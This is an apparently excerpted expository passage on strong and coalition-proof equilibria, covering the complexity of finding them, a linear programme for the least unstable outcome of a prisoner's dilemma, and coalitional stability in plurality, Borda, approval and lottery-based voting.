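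In a small case of their construction, players 2 and 3 each choose A or B, and player 1 makes one of four bets. If player 1 wins, player 1 gets 2 coins and the others lose 1 each. If player 1 loses, player 1 pays 2 coins and the others get 1 each.

| Bet | Player 1 wins if | Player 1 loses if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both choose A | at least one chooses B |
| 2 | at least one chooses B | both choose A |
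| 3 | only player 2 chooses A | only player 3 chooses A |
| 4 | only player 3 chooses A | only player 2 chooses A |

With the last two bets, nobody pays anything if players 2 and 3 make the same choice.

Suppose player 1 picks each bet with probability ¼, and players 2 and 3 each choose A with probability $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.707). Players 2 and 3 then both choose A half the time, so every bet is fair and everyone's expected payoff is zero. Player 1 cannot gain by changing bets, and players 2 and 3 cannot gain because the bets cancel out whatever they do. Player 1 and one or both of the others cannot all gain together, because the others lose whenever player 1 wins. The profile is therefore a strong equilibrium.

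In every strong equilibrium of this game, players 2 and 3 each choose A with the irrational probability $1/\sqrt2$. Player 1 can always expect at least zero by picking the four bets equally often. If player 1 expected more than zero, players 2 and 3 would both be losing, and they could both gain by switching to that probability. So player 1 must expect exactly zero, and no bet can be favourable. Since each bet has an opposite, all four must be fair. The last two are fair only if players 2 and 3 choose A with the same probability $p$, and the first two are then fair only if $p^2 = \tfrac12$.

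Berthelsen and Hansen use bets like these to represent any system of polynomial equations. The unknowns are the probabilities with which players 2 and 3 choose their actions, and player 1 can bet that either side of any equation is larger. Each player can also quit. If the equations have no solution, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to quit and lose 1. This equilibrium is not strong, because all three would do better if they played and player 1 picked the bets at random. The game therefore has a strong equilibrium exactly when the equations have a solution.

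The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether real numbers can satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. It is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Berthelsen and Hansen prove that deciding whether a three-player game has a strong equilibrium is equally hard, and the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists this problem as complete for the corresponding complexity class. The 2013 claim could therefore be right only if the existential theory of the reals were in NP.

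The 2013 method for checking a profile is still correct when the probabilities are rational numbers. Berthelsen and Hansen use it in their proof, rewriting the check as polynomial conditions on unknown probabilities.

### Why small random changes make the two-player problem easy

Worst-case results apply to the hardest games, which may be unusual. In their other 2013 paper, Gatti and colleagues construct two-player games in which the players must mix half of their $m$ actions at any strong equilibrium. On these games, an algorithm that tries one combination of supports after another may need a number of steps that grows like $2^m$. But the games depend on payoffs that lie exactly on a line, and small random changes to the payoffs move them off it.

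Braggion and colleagues use this in an algorithm that first checks every pure profile. If none is strong, it looks for the aligned or tied payoffs that a mixed strong equilibrium requires. It begins the exponential search through supports only if it finds some. After independent random changes to all the payoffs, the probability of such alignments or ties is zero, so the expected running time is polynomial (smoothed polynomial time).

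Finding a Nash equilibrium probably remains hard after small random changes to the payoffs. Strong equilibria are therefore easier to find than Nash equilibria after such changes, although they are harder to find in the worst case.

A Nash equilibrium of a slightly changed game is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original. But if all the strong equilibria of a two-player game are mixed, the changed game will almost certainly have none, so we learn nothing about them by solving it.

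Gatti and colleagues extended the smoothed result to more players by arguing that, with three players, the payoffs in the support of a mixed strong equilibrium must lie on a plane. The three-coin game in the fourth section is a counterexample, because its payoffs include (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which do not all lie on one plane. Mixed strong equilibria still have probability zero with three players, but an algorithm would need a different test to determine when it can safely skip the exponential search.

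### The least unstable outcome

When a game has no strong equilibrium, we can still ask which outcome gives coalitions the least to gain. Liu and colleagues propose choosing a correlated profile $\pi$, which is a probability distribution over all combinations of actions. They measure its instability by the largest average gain per member that any coalition can obtain, and choose the profile that makes this as small as possible:

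$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{S}\ \max_{a'_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a'_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a)\bigr].$$

The coalition chooses its joint action $a'_S$ before it sees any signal. Liu and colleagues call a solution a minimum average-strong equilibrium.

A solution always exists. For any one coalition and joint action, the average gain is linear in the probabilities $\pi(a)$. There are finitely many such gains, so the largest is continuous in $\pi$. The set of probability distributions is closed and bounded, so this continuous function reaches its minimum on it.

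The minimum may be positive, so the solution may still be unstable. If it is zero or less, no coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members, because such a deviation would make their average gain positive.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a linear programme

Liu and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with the first section's payoffs divided by five. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The solution is to toss a fair coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates.

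We can verify this with a linear programme. The table shows what the three relevant deviations gain from each outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Player 1 defects | Player 2 defects | Both cooperate (average gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $a$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | $b$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only player 1 defects | $c$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

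We can ignore the other deviations. A player never gains by switching alone to cooperation, and the pair's average payoff is highest when both cooperate. The problem is therefore to minimise $w$ subject to $a + b + c + d = 1$, with no negative probabilities, and

$$0.4a + 0.2b \le w, \qquad 0.4a + 0.2c \le w, \qquad 0.1b + 0.1c + 0.4d \le w.$$

The fair coin has $b = c = \tfrac12$ and $a = d = 0$, which makes all three left-hand sides 0.1. To show that no other profile does better, we add the inequalities with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½:

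$$0.2a + 0.1b + 0.1c + 0.2d \le w.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the left-hand side is at least 0.1, and so is $w$. For $w$ to equal 0.1, $a$ and $d$ must be zero. The first two inequalities then limit $b$ and $c$ to at most ½ each, so the fair coin is the only solution.

Under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, some coalition can deviate for an average gain of 0.4, four times as much. The coin also raises the players' total payoff from 0.4 under mutual defection to 1. But after the toss, the player who has to cooperate gets nothing and could get 0.2 by defecting. The plan works only if something outside the game, such as a small penalty or the effort of deviating, outweighs that gain.

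Liu and colleagues also use their method to calculate the highest total payoff players can achieve when each could gain up to a set amount by deviating alone. In this game, allowing each player an expected gain of up to 0.1 raises the highest total from 0.4 to 1. Allowing up to 0.4 raises it only to 1.2, the total from mutual cooperation.

The least unstable outcome can still be very unstable. In the fifth section's game of choosing partners, any pair can secure 5 coins in total by naming each other, while all three players together never get more than 5. A pair's average gain per member from doing this is half the difference between 5 and the pair's current expected total. Averaged over the three pairs, this gain is at least $(15 - 2 \times 5)/6 = 5/6$. An equal lottery over the three partnerships achieves this minimum. Each player then expects 5/3 coins, so a pair can still raise its members'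 payoffs by half on average.

### What averaging assumes about transfers

Averaging treats gains as if members could share them through side payments, as in the second section. If one member gains 3 and another loses 1, the average gain is 1, and the first could pay the second 2, leaving both ahead by 1. Aumann's definition does not count this deviation, because one member loses before any payment. The average also makes sense only if the players' payoffs are in comparable units, such as money.

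In the prisoner's dilemma, transfers don't change the pair's incentive to abandon the coin. Each player expects 0.5 from the coin and would get 0.6 from mutual cooperation, so both gain 0.1 without a transfer. Transfers do matter in the first section's coordination game, where (B, B) has payoffs (2, 2) and (C, C) has payoffs (2, 3). (B, B) is strong, but by Liu and colleagues' measure the pair gains an average of 0.5 from moving to (C, C).

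A measure closer to Aumann's definition would use the smallest gain within the coalition. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this measure is NP-hard, even approximately and even when the payoff table is small. This may be because, under the weights test, we would have to choose both the profile and the weights on the members for each coalition, and their product makes the problem nonlinear. Using the largest gain instead keeps the problem linear, but it counts a deviation even if only one member benefits.

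### Games with many players

The linear programme has one unknown for each combination of actions, so a game with 30 players and two actions each has over a billion unknowns. Many large games can be described much more briefly because each player's payoff depends on only a few other players, but this does not always make the problem easy. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum average gain is NP-hard in such games, including when only single players can deviate.

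In many of these games, it is easy to compute a correlated profile from which no single player can gain by deviating. Finding the minimum is hard because it may be below zero, meaning that every player would strictly lose by deviating, and one must then find the profile with the largest such margin.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a "correlator", who chooses the profile, and a "deviator", who chooses a coalition and its joint action. In each round, both choose what would have done best against the other's past choices, with random noise added. The correlator's average choice approaches a solution, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

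The algorithm divides the players into small overlapping groups so that it can find each round's best choice without checking every combination of actions. It solves the problem within each group for every choice by the players that group shares with neighbouring groups, then combines the results.

How small the groups can be depends on a network that links two players if both affect the same person's payoff. If the network is a tree, groups of two are enough, but if all players are linked to each other, one group must contain them all. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. Liu and colleagues show that this exponential growth is essentially unavoidable if a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are is true.

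The running time is also proportional to the number of coalitions considered. Thirty players can form over a billion coalitions but only 435 pairs, so for large games the method is practical only if the analyst limits which coalitions can form.

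## Votes in which each ballot is a fixed choice

A vote is a finite game in which the players are the voters and the actions are the ballots they can cast. The voting rule determines a winner for each combination of ballots. Each voter ranks the options and cares only about which one wins. We assume for now that nobody randomises, alone or in a coalition, and that a fixed order of the options settles ties. Each combination of ballots then produces exactly one winner, so we need only the voters' rankings to describe their preferences.

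### Why Nash equilibrium predicts so little

Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose at least three people vote, and all name the same option, which they all rank last. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a single voter who switches cannot change the winner. Laslier and Sanver (2010) point out in *The Basic Approval Voting Game* that under most voting rules, no voter can change the result alone once the winner leads by more than two votes, so almost any option can win at some Nash equilibrium.

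Such cases can occur even if we assume that nobody casts a weakly dominated ballot, meaning one that never does better than some other ballot and sometimes does worse. With three options and plurality rule, this assumption only rules out voting for one's last choice. Messner and Polborn (2005) give an example with eleven voters in *Robust Political Equilibria Under Plurality and Runoff Rule*.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
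|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | A | B |

Most voters rank C first, and B would lose a two-way vote against either rival. But if the first five voters choose B and the other six split evenly between A and C, B wins with 5 votes to 3 each for A and C, and nobody has voted for their last choice. If ties between A and B go to B, no single voter can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The six voters who like C best could elect C by all voting for C, but a Nash equilibrium only has to be stable against one voter switching alone.

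### Strong equilibrium picks the Condorcet winner

Allowing coalitions to deviate narrows the prediction considerably. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two options. Under plurality rule, an option then wins at some strong equilibrium exactly when it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote.

To prove this, suppose first that $x$ is the Condorcet winner and that everyone votes for $x$. A coalition that wants to elect $y$ instead can include only voters who prefer $y$ to $x$, and they are fewer than half. The rest still vote for $x$, so $x$ still wins and no coalition can profit.

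Now suppose that $x$ wins but is not the Condorcet winner. Since pairwise votes cannot end in a tie, a majority prefers some other option $y$ to $x$. If everyone in this majority votes for $y$, then $y$ has more than half the votes and wins, whatever the other ballots are. Every member of the majority gains, so the original ballots were not a strong equilibrium.

The theorem identifies the winner, but some sets of ballots that elect the Condorcet winner are not stable. *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) uses a 17-voter example from Hervé Moulin.

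| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | b | c |
| 4 | b | a | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Here a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 9 to 8 and c by 10 to 7. But if everyone votes for their favourite, b wins with 8 votes against 6 for a and 3 for c. The nine voters who prefer a to b can then all vote for a, which wins by 9 to 8.

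Those ballots are not a strong equilibrium either. Seven voters prefer c to a, and if they all switch to c, it wins with 7 votes against 6 for a and 4 for b. When everyone votes for a, the Condorcet winner, the same seven voters cannot change the outcome, because a keeps ten votes. It has enough votes to win only because some voters who would rather see b win vote for a.

Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, describe an election in which people could make such moves openly. When the postal reformer Rowland Hill taught at his father's school, the pupils elected a committee by standing next to the boy they liked best. Some boys in large groups saw that their favourite had more supporters than he needed and moved to help someone else, while supporters of hopeless candidates went to their next choice. Sertel and Sanver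 observe that if a few voters elected one person this way, the process would end, if it ended at all, at a strong equilibrium of plurality voting.

### Majority cycles

The procedure might never stop, because there may be no Condorcet winner. The smallest example has three voters and three options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
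| 3 | z | x | y |

If x wins, voters 2 and 3 both prefer z and can elect it. If z wins, voters 1 and 2 can elect y, and if y wins, voters 1 and 3 can elect x. Two voters can always gain by changing their votes together, so plurality voting has no strong equilibrium here. Such cycles are not very common when there are few voters and options. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a cycle.

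Requiring more than a simple majority for change can restore stability. Suppose x is the status quo and stays in place unless all three voters name the same alternative. Voter 1 would never help to replace x, so x is stable. But y or z would be just as stable if it were the status quo.

### Which other rules give the same result

The proof for plurality rule used only the fact that a majority can elect any option by putting it first. Sertel and Sanver show that the result extends to every rule that has this property and treats all voters alike. With a fixed tie-break, these rules include plurality with a runoff and the single transferable vote, which uses voters' rankings to eliminate the weakest candidates one by one. If the number of voters is even, any option that beats all others outright can win at a strong equilibrium, but no option that loses a pairwise vote can.

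When people vote sincerely, each of these rules can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, as plurality does in the 17-voter example, where b wins. At strong equilibria they all elect the Condorcet winner, which Sertel and Sanver call "a somewhat striking irony".

The Borda count is different. With three options, each ballot gives 2 points to the first option, 1 to the second and none to the third. Suppose five of nine voters rank x first, while the other four rank y first, z second and x last. Although x is the first choice of a majority, the vote has no strong equilibrium:

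- If x wins, the five have given it at most 10 points, and they have given y and z at least 5 points between them. One of those two therefore has at least 3 points from the five. The other four can all put that option first, which brings it to at least 11, and put x last.
- If x does not win, the five can all put x first for 10 points or more. By dividing their second places between y and z in the right way, they can keep both of those below x.

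Whichever side moves last can get the result it wants. Sertel and Sanver's general theorem explains the difference with two coalition sizes. The first is the smallest size at which a coalition that knows the other ballots can always elect any option it likes. The second is the smallest size at which a coalition can ever elect its option when everyone else puts the same rival first. An option can win at a strong equilibrium only if, for each rival, the number of voters who prefer that rival is below the first size. If that number is below the second size for every rival, the option certainly can win. For plurality, both sizes are a bare majority when the number of voters is odd. For the Borda count with $m$ options, the first is about half of the voters and the second is about $1/m$ of them.

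### Approval voting

Under approval voting, voters may approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. As with plurality, a majority that prefers $y$ to the current winner can elect $y$ by approving only $y$, so only a Condorcet winner can win at a strong equilibrium. Brams and Sanver show that a Condorcet winner can always win at one where every voter casts a sincere ballot. A ballot is sincere if a voter who approves a candidate also approves every candidate they like better.

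Their construction starts with the candidate to be elected. Voters who rank this candidate last approve only their own favourite. All other voters approve this candidate and every candidate they rank higher. For candidate a in the 17-voter example, this gives the following ballots.

| Number of voters | Ranking | Candidates approved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c | a |
| 4 | b, a, c | a and b |
| 4 | b, c, a | b |
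| 3 | c, a, b | a and c |

The totals are 13 approvals for a, 8 for b and 3 for c. The eight voters who prefer b to a can withdraw four approvals from a, which leaves it with 9, but b cannot get more than 8. The seven who prefer c to a can reduce a to 10 and raise c to 7. Neither coalition can defeat a, and no other coalition has a reason to try.

The same reasoning works for any Condorcet winner. For each rival, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner, and with these ballots everyone in that majority approves the Condorcet winner but not the rival. None of them would join a coalition to elect the rival, so more than half of the voters still approve the Condorcet winner and fewer than half approve the rival.

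The freedom to approve different numbers of candidates matters in this example. If each voter sincerely approves one candidate, b wins with 8 votes, and if each approves two, b beats a by 14 to 13.

The result depends on the fixed tie-break. Laslier and Sanver state it for ties settled by a fair lottery, but it can fail under that rule because some voters may prefer forcing a tie to accepting their second choice.

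Approval voting can also elect much less popular candidates. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters rank a first, two rank b first and two rank c first. If each voter approves only their favourite, a wins with three approvals, although the other four rank a last. Those four could defeat a by all approving both b and c. Strong equilibrium assumes that they will find this plan. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) notes that neither Brams and Sanver nor Sertel and Sanver consider whether voters would reach a strong equilibrium in practice.

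### Options on a line

Majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median of the favourites is then the Condorcet winner. For instance, the median voter and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer it to any option on its right. Plurality voting therefore has a strong equilibrium that elects the median.

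Groups sometimes choose a number in other ways, such as by averaging everyone's proposals. *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness* (Yamamura, 2011) studies rules under which the outcomes that one voter can reach, given the others' ballots, form an interval. Averaging has this property, but plurality generally does not. If six voters split evenly between the two ends of the line, a seventh can elect either end under plurality but nothing in between.

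For each group $S$, imagine a contest in which its members try to make the outcome as low as possible while everyone else tries to make it as high as possible. Yamamura proves that a strong equilibrium exists for all single-peaked preferences if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Each contest has a definite value $\alpha_S$. The lowest ceiling that the group can impose on the outcome equals the highest floor that the others can impose.
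2. For any voter $i$ outside $S$ and any target between $\alpha_{S \cup \{i\}}$ and $\alpha_S$, voter $i$ has a ballot that makes the target the value of the contest between $S$ and the remaining voters.

When these conditions hold, all strong equilibria have the same outcome. If we number the voters from the lowest favourite $p_1$ to the highest $p_n$, the outcome is the median of the $2n+1$ numbers

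$$p_1, \dots, p_n,\ \alpha_{\varnothing},\ \alpha_{\{1\}},\ \alpha_{\{1,2\}},\ \dots,\ \alpha_{\{1,\dots,n\}}.$$

Suppose three people each propose a number from 0 to 100 and the outcome is the average. If none, one, two or all three of them propose 0 and the rest propose 100, the outcome is 100, 66.7, 33.3 or 0. If the voters' favourites are 20, 30 and 90, the median of these four outcomes and the three favourites is 33.3. This is the outcome of the strong equilibrium, in which the first two voters propose 0 and the third proposes 100. The first two would like a lower outcome and the third a higher one, but each is already proposing the most extreme number allowed in that direction. The outcome differs from both the average of the favourites (46.7) and their median (30). If the second voter's favourite were 50, the outcome would be 50, because that voter could propose 50 while the other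 two proposed 0 and 100.

Both conditions hold if each voter has one ballot that always pushes the outcome as low as that voter can make it, and another that always pushes it as high as that voter can make it. Rules that take the average or the median of the ballots meet this requirement. Under such rules, the strong equilibria are the same as the coalition-proof ones.

Yamamura also gives a rule with no strong equilibrium. Two voters each send one of three messages, x, y or z. Option 1 wins if either sends x. Otherwise, option 3 wins if their messages match and option 2 wins if they differ.

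Suppose the first voter likes option 2 best, the second likes option 3 best, and both like option 1 least. If 2 wins, the second voter can change the result to 3 by matching the first. If 3 wins, the first voter can change it to 2 by switching between y and z. If 1 wins, both gain by moving away from x together. Yet both sending x, which elects 1, is coalition-proof, because one of them would break any agreement to do something else.

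### Coalition-proof voting under plurality and runoff rules

Coalition-proofness, which counts only deviations that their members would stick to, also gives different results from strong equilibrium under plurality rule. In the majority cycle above, suppose that everyone votes for x and that y would win a three-way tie. Voters 2 and 3 could elect z together, but if they agreed to do so, voter 2 could switch to y, their favourite, which would then win the three-way tie. Sertel and Sanver use this example to show that a vote can have a coalition-proof equilibrium without a Condorcet winner. In another example, the coalition-proof winner loses to the Condorcet winner.

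Messner and Polborn adapt coalition-proofness to large elections. In their model, voters with the same ranking follow a common leader, and the leaders can make joint plans as long as no leader has a reason to break them. Each vote has a small chance of going uncounted, so no voter can be certain their ballot won't matter.

Because of this uncertainty, at most two candidates receive votes in equilibrium. This matches Duverger's law, the observation that plurality rule tends to produce two-party competition. The uncertainty also rules out an equilibrium in which everyone votes for the Condorcet winner, because anyone who prefers another candidate would do better to vote for that candidate in case enough other votes go uncounted.

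Without that protection, a Condorcet winner can lose. Consider 13 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B or C | C or B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by 7 to 6. Suppose only A and B receive votes, and A leads by 7 to 6. The six voters who prefer C to A can all switch to C, who then wins with 6 votes against 5 for A and 2 for B. C is the favourite of four of them. The other two like B best, but if they returned to B, A would win with 5 votes against 4 each for B and C. The plan is therefore self-enforcing. If only A and C receive votes, the same argument works with B in place of C, so A cannot win in either case.

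Messner and Polborn show that a candidate with a "strategic majority" is certain to win under plurality rule. A candidate has a strategic majority if, for every rival, the voters who rank the candidate first outnumber those who prefer the rival. In the example, A does not have one, because five voters rank A first and six prefer C to A.

Under runoff rule, the top two candidates go to a second round if no candidate has more than half the votes. The six votes for C are not a majority of 13, so C would face A again and lose by 7 to 6. Messner and Polborn prove that with three candidates and no ties, the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only equilibrium winner under runoff rule. If the three candidates form a majority cycle, both rules still have a unique equilibrium in their sense, although no strong equilibrium exists.

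### Voters who share a goal but have different information

So far, every voter has known which option they prefer. In practice, voters' preferences often depend on facts nobody knows for certain. Suppose a committee must accept or reject restrictions during an epidemic, and every member wants to accept them only if the virus is dangerous. Each member receives a private signal, which is "dangerous" with probability 0.9 if the virus is dangerous and 0.4 if it is not.

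In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that it need not be a Nash equilibrium for all members to vote according to their signals, because a vote matters only when the others are tied. With three members, the other two split with probability 0.18 if the virus is dangerous and 0.48 if it is not. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, a member whose signal was "dangerous" should conclude from a tie that the virus is 54% likely to be harmless, and should therefore vote to reject.

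*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies coalitions that can plan their votes before the signals arrive. Voters may base their ballots on their signals and may also randomise. Some voters always want to accept and some always want to reject, but neither group is large enough to decide the vote alone. The target outcome is the "informed majority decision", the option that would win if everyone knew the facts.

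Exact strong equilibria may not exist in this setting, however many people vote. Han and colleagues therefore use an approximate form of super strong equilibrium, which counts a coalition's deviation only if no member loses and at least one gains more than some amount $\varepsilon$. They assume that people who always want the same option vote for it. As the electorate grows, profiles are then stable with $\varepsilon$ shrinking towards zero exactly when the probability of reaching the informed majority decision approaches 1. Such profiles always exist.

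If the vote almost always reaches the right decision, voters whose preferences depend on the facts have almost nothing to gain from changing their votes together. Those who always want to accept and those who always want to reject cannot both gain much from the same change, and each group already votes for its side. If the vote often goes wrong, the voters whose preferences depend on the facts can all gain by agreeing on a better plan.

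In one of the paper's examples, 20% of voters always accept, 30% always reject and 50% want to accept only if the risk is high. Acceptance needs 60% of the votes. The signal says "high" with probability 0.75 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the 50% follow their signals, the expected share for accepting when the risk is high is

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.575,$$

which is too low. Suppose they instead accept with probability 0.96 after a "high" signal and 0.48 after a "low" one. The expected share is now 62% if the risk is high and 48.8% if it is low. In a large electorate, the actual shares will almost certainly be close to these, so the vote will reach the right decision in both cases.

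Voters may find it hard to work out such probabilities. Han (2026), in *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting*, shows that a non-binding poll before the vote allows a simpler equilibrium, in which people report their signals in the poll and then vote for whatever they prefer after seeing the result. Han also simulated votes with language models as voters. When the signals were biased towards one answer, DeepSeek R1 agents reached the informed majority decision 88% of the time with a poll and 56% without one. With GPT-4o agents, the poll made almost no difference.

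### When two groups want opposite things

The result changes if two groups respond to the same facts in opposite ways. For example, one group may want a policy only if it raises inflation, and the other only if it doesn't. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies when the larger group gets what it would want if it knew the facts. The paper uses an approximate form of k-strong equilibrium, which considers only coalitions of at most $k$ members.

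*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) again assumes that coalitions plan before the signals arrive. It also defines a weaker concept, which counts a deviation only if it benefits every member of the coalition, whatever their private information is.

In Han's main example, a signal is correct with probability 0.7 if inflation will be high and 0.8 if it will be low. The table shows how large a coalition can be while some stable profile still reliably gives the majority its informed choice.

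| Majority's share of voters | Coalitions must be smaller than this share of all voters |
|---|---|
| Over 68.75% | No limit |
| 62.5% to 68.75% | 31.25% |
| About 55.6% to 62.5% | 2.5 times the majority's share above 50%, so about 14% to 31.25% |
| About 52.6% to 55.6% | About 13% to 14% |
| Just over 50% to about 52.6% | A quarter of the majority's share, so about 12.5% to 13% |

Only coalitions within the minority matter, because members of the majority lose if the vote becomes less reliable. Suppose 65% of voters belong to the majority and follow their signals, while the other 35% always vote to accept. The expected share of votes to accept is 80.5% if inflation will be high and 48% if it will be low, so the majority gets the outcome it wants in both cases. The minority cannot raise the 48%, since all its members already vote to accept. To lower the 80.5% to half, 30.5% of all voters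 would have to switch to rejecting. The majority can raise the required 30.5% to almost 31.25% by accepting slightly more often after a "low" signal.

Even a majority of 51% can get its informed choice if no coalition includes as much as 12.75% of the electorate. But bad outcomes can also persist when only small coalitions can form. If everyone votes to accept regardless of their signals, no coalition of less than half the voters can change the result. Han proves that whenever coalitions are limited to half the electorate or less, some stable profiles fail to deliver the informed majority decision. If larger coalitions can form, every stable profile delivers it, but there may be no stable profile when the two groups are close in size.

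## Votes in which coalitions can use lotteries

When every ballot is a fixed choice, the voters' rankings determine which results are stable. If a coalition can draw lots to decide how its members vote, stability also depends on how much they like each option, and some results that were stable no longer are. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, imagines two parties that together have a majority in a race for mayor. They might agree on an even lottery between Smith and Jones to stop Brown from winning.

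### Three players and one prize

Three players each nominate one of the three, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins 300 coins. If each player gets one nomination, nobody wins anything. The winner cannot share the prize.

Suppose everyone nominates player 1. This outcome is stable against every fixed joint deviation because player 1 already has the highest possible payoff, and if players 2 and 3 elect one of themselves instead, the other still gets nothing.

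But players 2 and 3 can toss a coin and both nominate whoever wins the toss. Each then expects 150 coins. If each instead tosses a separate coin to decide which of the two to nominate, they agree half the time and expect 75 each, which is still more than nothing. That plan would not last, because either player could raise their expected payoff to 150 by always nominating themselves. With a shared coin, the loser of the toss has no way to win and so has no reason to break the agreement.

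No other outcome is stable either if players can share a coin. The three expected payoffs add up to at most 300, so the two lowest, $u$ and $v$, add up to at most 200. These two players can always win the prize by nominating the same person, whatever the third does. If they toss a biased coin that picks the first with probability $(u+50)/300$, the first expects $u + 50$ and the second expects $250 - u$, which is at least $v + 50$, so both gain. The argument also covers random agreements, such as an equal three-way lottery, which two players would replace with a lottery between themselves.

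The game has no strong equilibrium even if players must randomise separately. In every Nash equilibrium, some player always nominates themselves, while one of the other two has an expected payoff of zero and the other has an expected payoff below 300. Those two can both gain if each nominates the better-off one most of the time and the worse-off one with a small enough probability.

*Freaky unfairness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a version in which the winner can share the prize. The three players are programs that can read each other's code. Programs that recognise each other as copies elect one of their number, and if all three are copies, the winner gives everyone 100 coins. If one player is a different program, the two copies share the prize and the different one gets nothing. Two players who deviate together can take 150 coins each, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium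 but not a strong one.

No other way of sharing the prize would be safe from every pair, because each pair would have to get at least 300. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 900. Each player belongs to two pairs, so this sum is twice the amount shared, which would have to be at least 450.

### When a coin toss beats a compromise

The voters in the nomination game are indifferent between some outcomes, which the earlier theorem about Condorcet winners ruled out. Lotteries can upset a Condorcet winner even when nobody is indifferent. Suppose three people use plurality voting to choose between a, b and a compromise, x. Two of them have opposite favourites:

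| Voter | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

A value of 0.4 means the voter is indifferent between x and a lottery with a 40% chance of their favourite and a 60% chance of their last choice. Voter 3 likes x best, and x wins three-way ties.

The Condorcet winner is x, since two of the three voters prefer it to a and two prefer it to b. If everyone votes for x, no fixed joint deviation helps all its members, because voters 1 and 2 cannot agree on a replacement. But they can toss a coin and both vote for a or both for b, which is worth 0.5 to each. They also gain if each separately votes for a or b with equal probability. They then elect a and b a quarter of the time each, and otherwise the three-way tie goes to x, so each expects

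$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 = 0.45.$$

If both voters value x at $m$ instead of 0.4, the shared coin still gives each of them 0.5, and the separate coins give each $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 m$. Both amounts exceed $m$ exactly when $m$ is below 0.5. When $m$ is 0.5 or more, no lottery can help both voters, because their values for a add up to 1, as do their values for b, while their values for x add up to $2m$, which is at least 1.

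The two voters may also differ in how much they like the compromise. If voter 1 values x at $m_1$ and voter 2 values it at $m_2$, a coin that picks a with probability $p$ helps both if $p > m_1$ and $1 - p > m_2$. Some $p$ satisfies both conditions exactly when

$$m_1 + m_2 < 1.$$

The weights test from the second section gives the same condition. Separate coins again work whenever a shared one does, because a split vote elects x, which leaves the voters no worse off than when they started.

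Zeckhauser derived this condition in 1969, with each voter's values on a scale from 0 to 100. If the two voters value the compromise at 70 and 60, the first will accept only lotteries that give their favourite at least a 70% chance, and the second only those that give theirs at least a 60% chance, so they cannot agree. If they value it at 40 and 20, both prefer any lottery that gives the first voter's favourite a chance between 40% and 80% to the compromise.

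When $m_1 + m_2$ is below 1, no other result can replace x as a strong equilibrium outcome. If a had any chance of winning, voters 2 and 3 could shift that chance to x, which they both prefer. Voters 1 and 3 could likewise shift any chance of b to x. The vote therefore has no strong equilibrium when coalitions can use joint lotteries. It does have one when $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 0.6, although each voter ranks the options in the same order in both cases.

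The same reasoning works for plurality voting with any odd number of voters and no indifference. An option can win at a strong equilibrium against correlated deviations exactly when no majority unanimously prefers some lottery to it. Such an option must be a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner fails this condition if a majority unanimously prefers some lottery to it.

### The 101 Club

Zeckhauser illustrates the problem with a club that has to choose one form of entertainment. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. Each group of fifty likes the musical only slightly more than the other group's favourite. The musical beats each alternative by 51 to 50 in a pairwise vote, but an even lottery between football and ballet beats it by 100 to 1.

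The lottery is no more stable than the musical. If the one lover of musicals prefers ballet to football, then 51 members prefer ballet for certain to the lottery. But 51 members prefer the musical to ballet, so the club is back where it started. Zeckhauser proves that this always happens in pairwise majority votes with three options. If no single option can beat everything else, including the lotteries, then something also beats every lottery. (Exact ties can cause exceptions, but the lottery then does no better than the options in it.)

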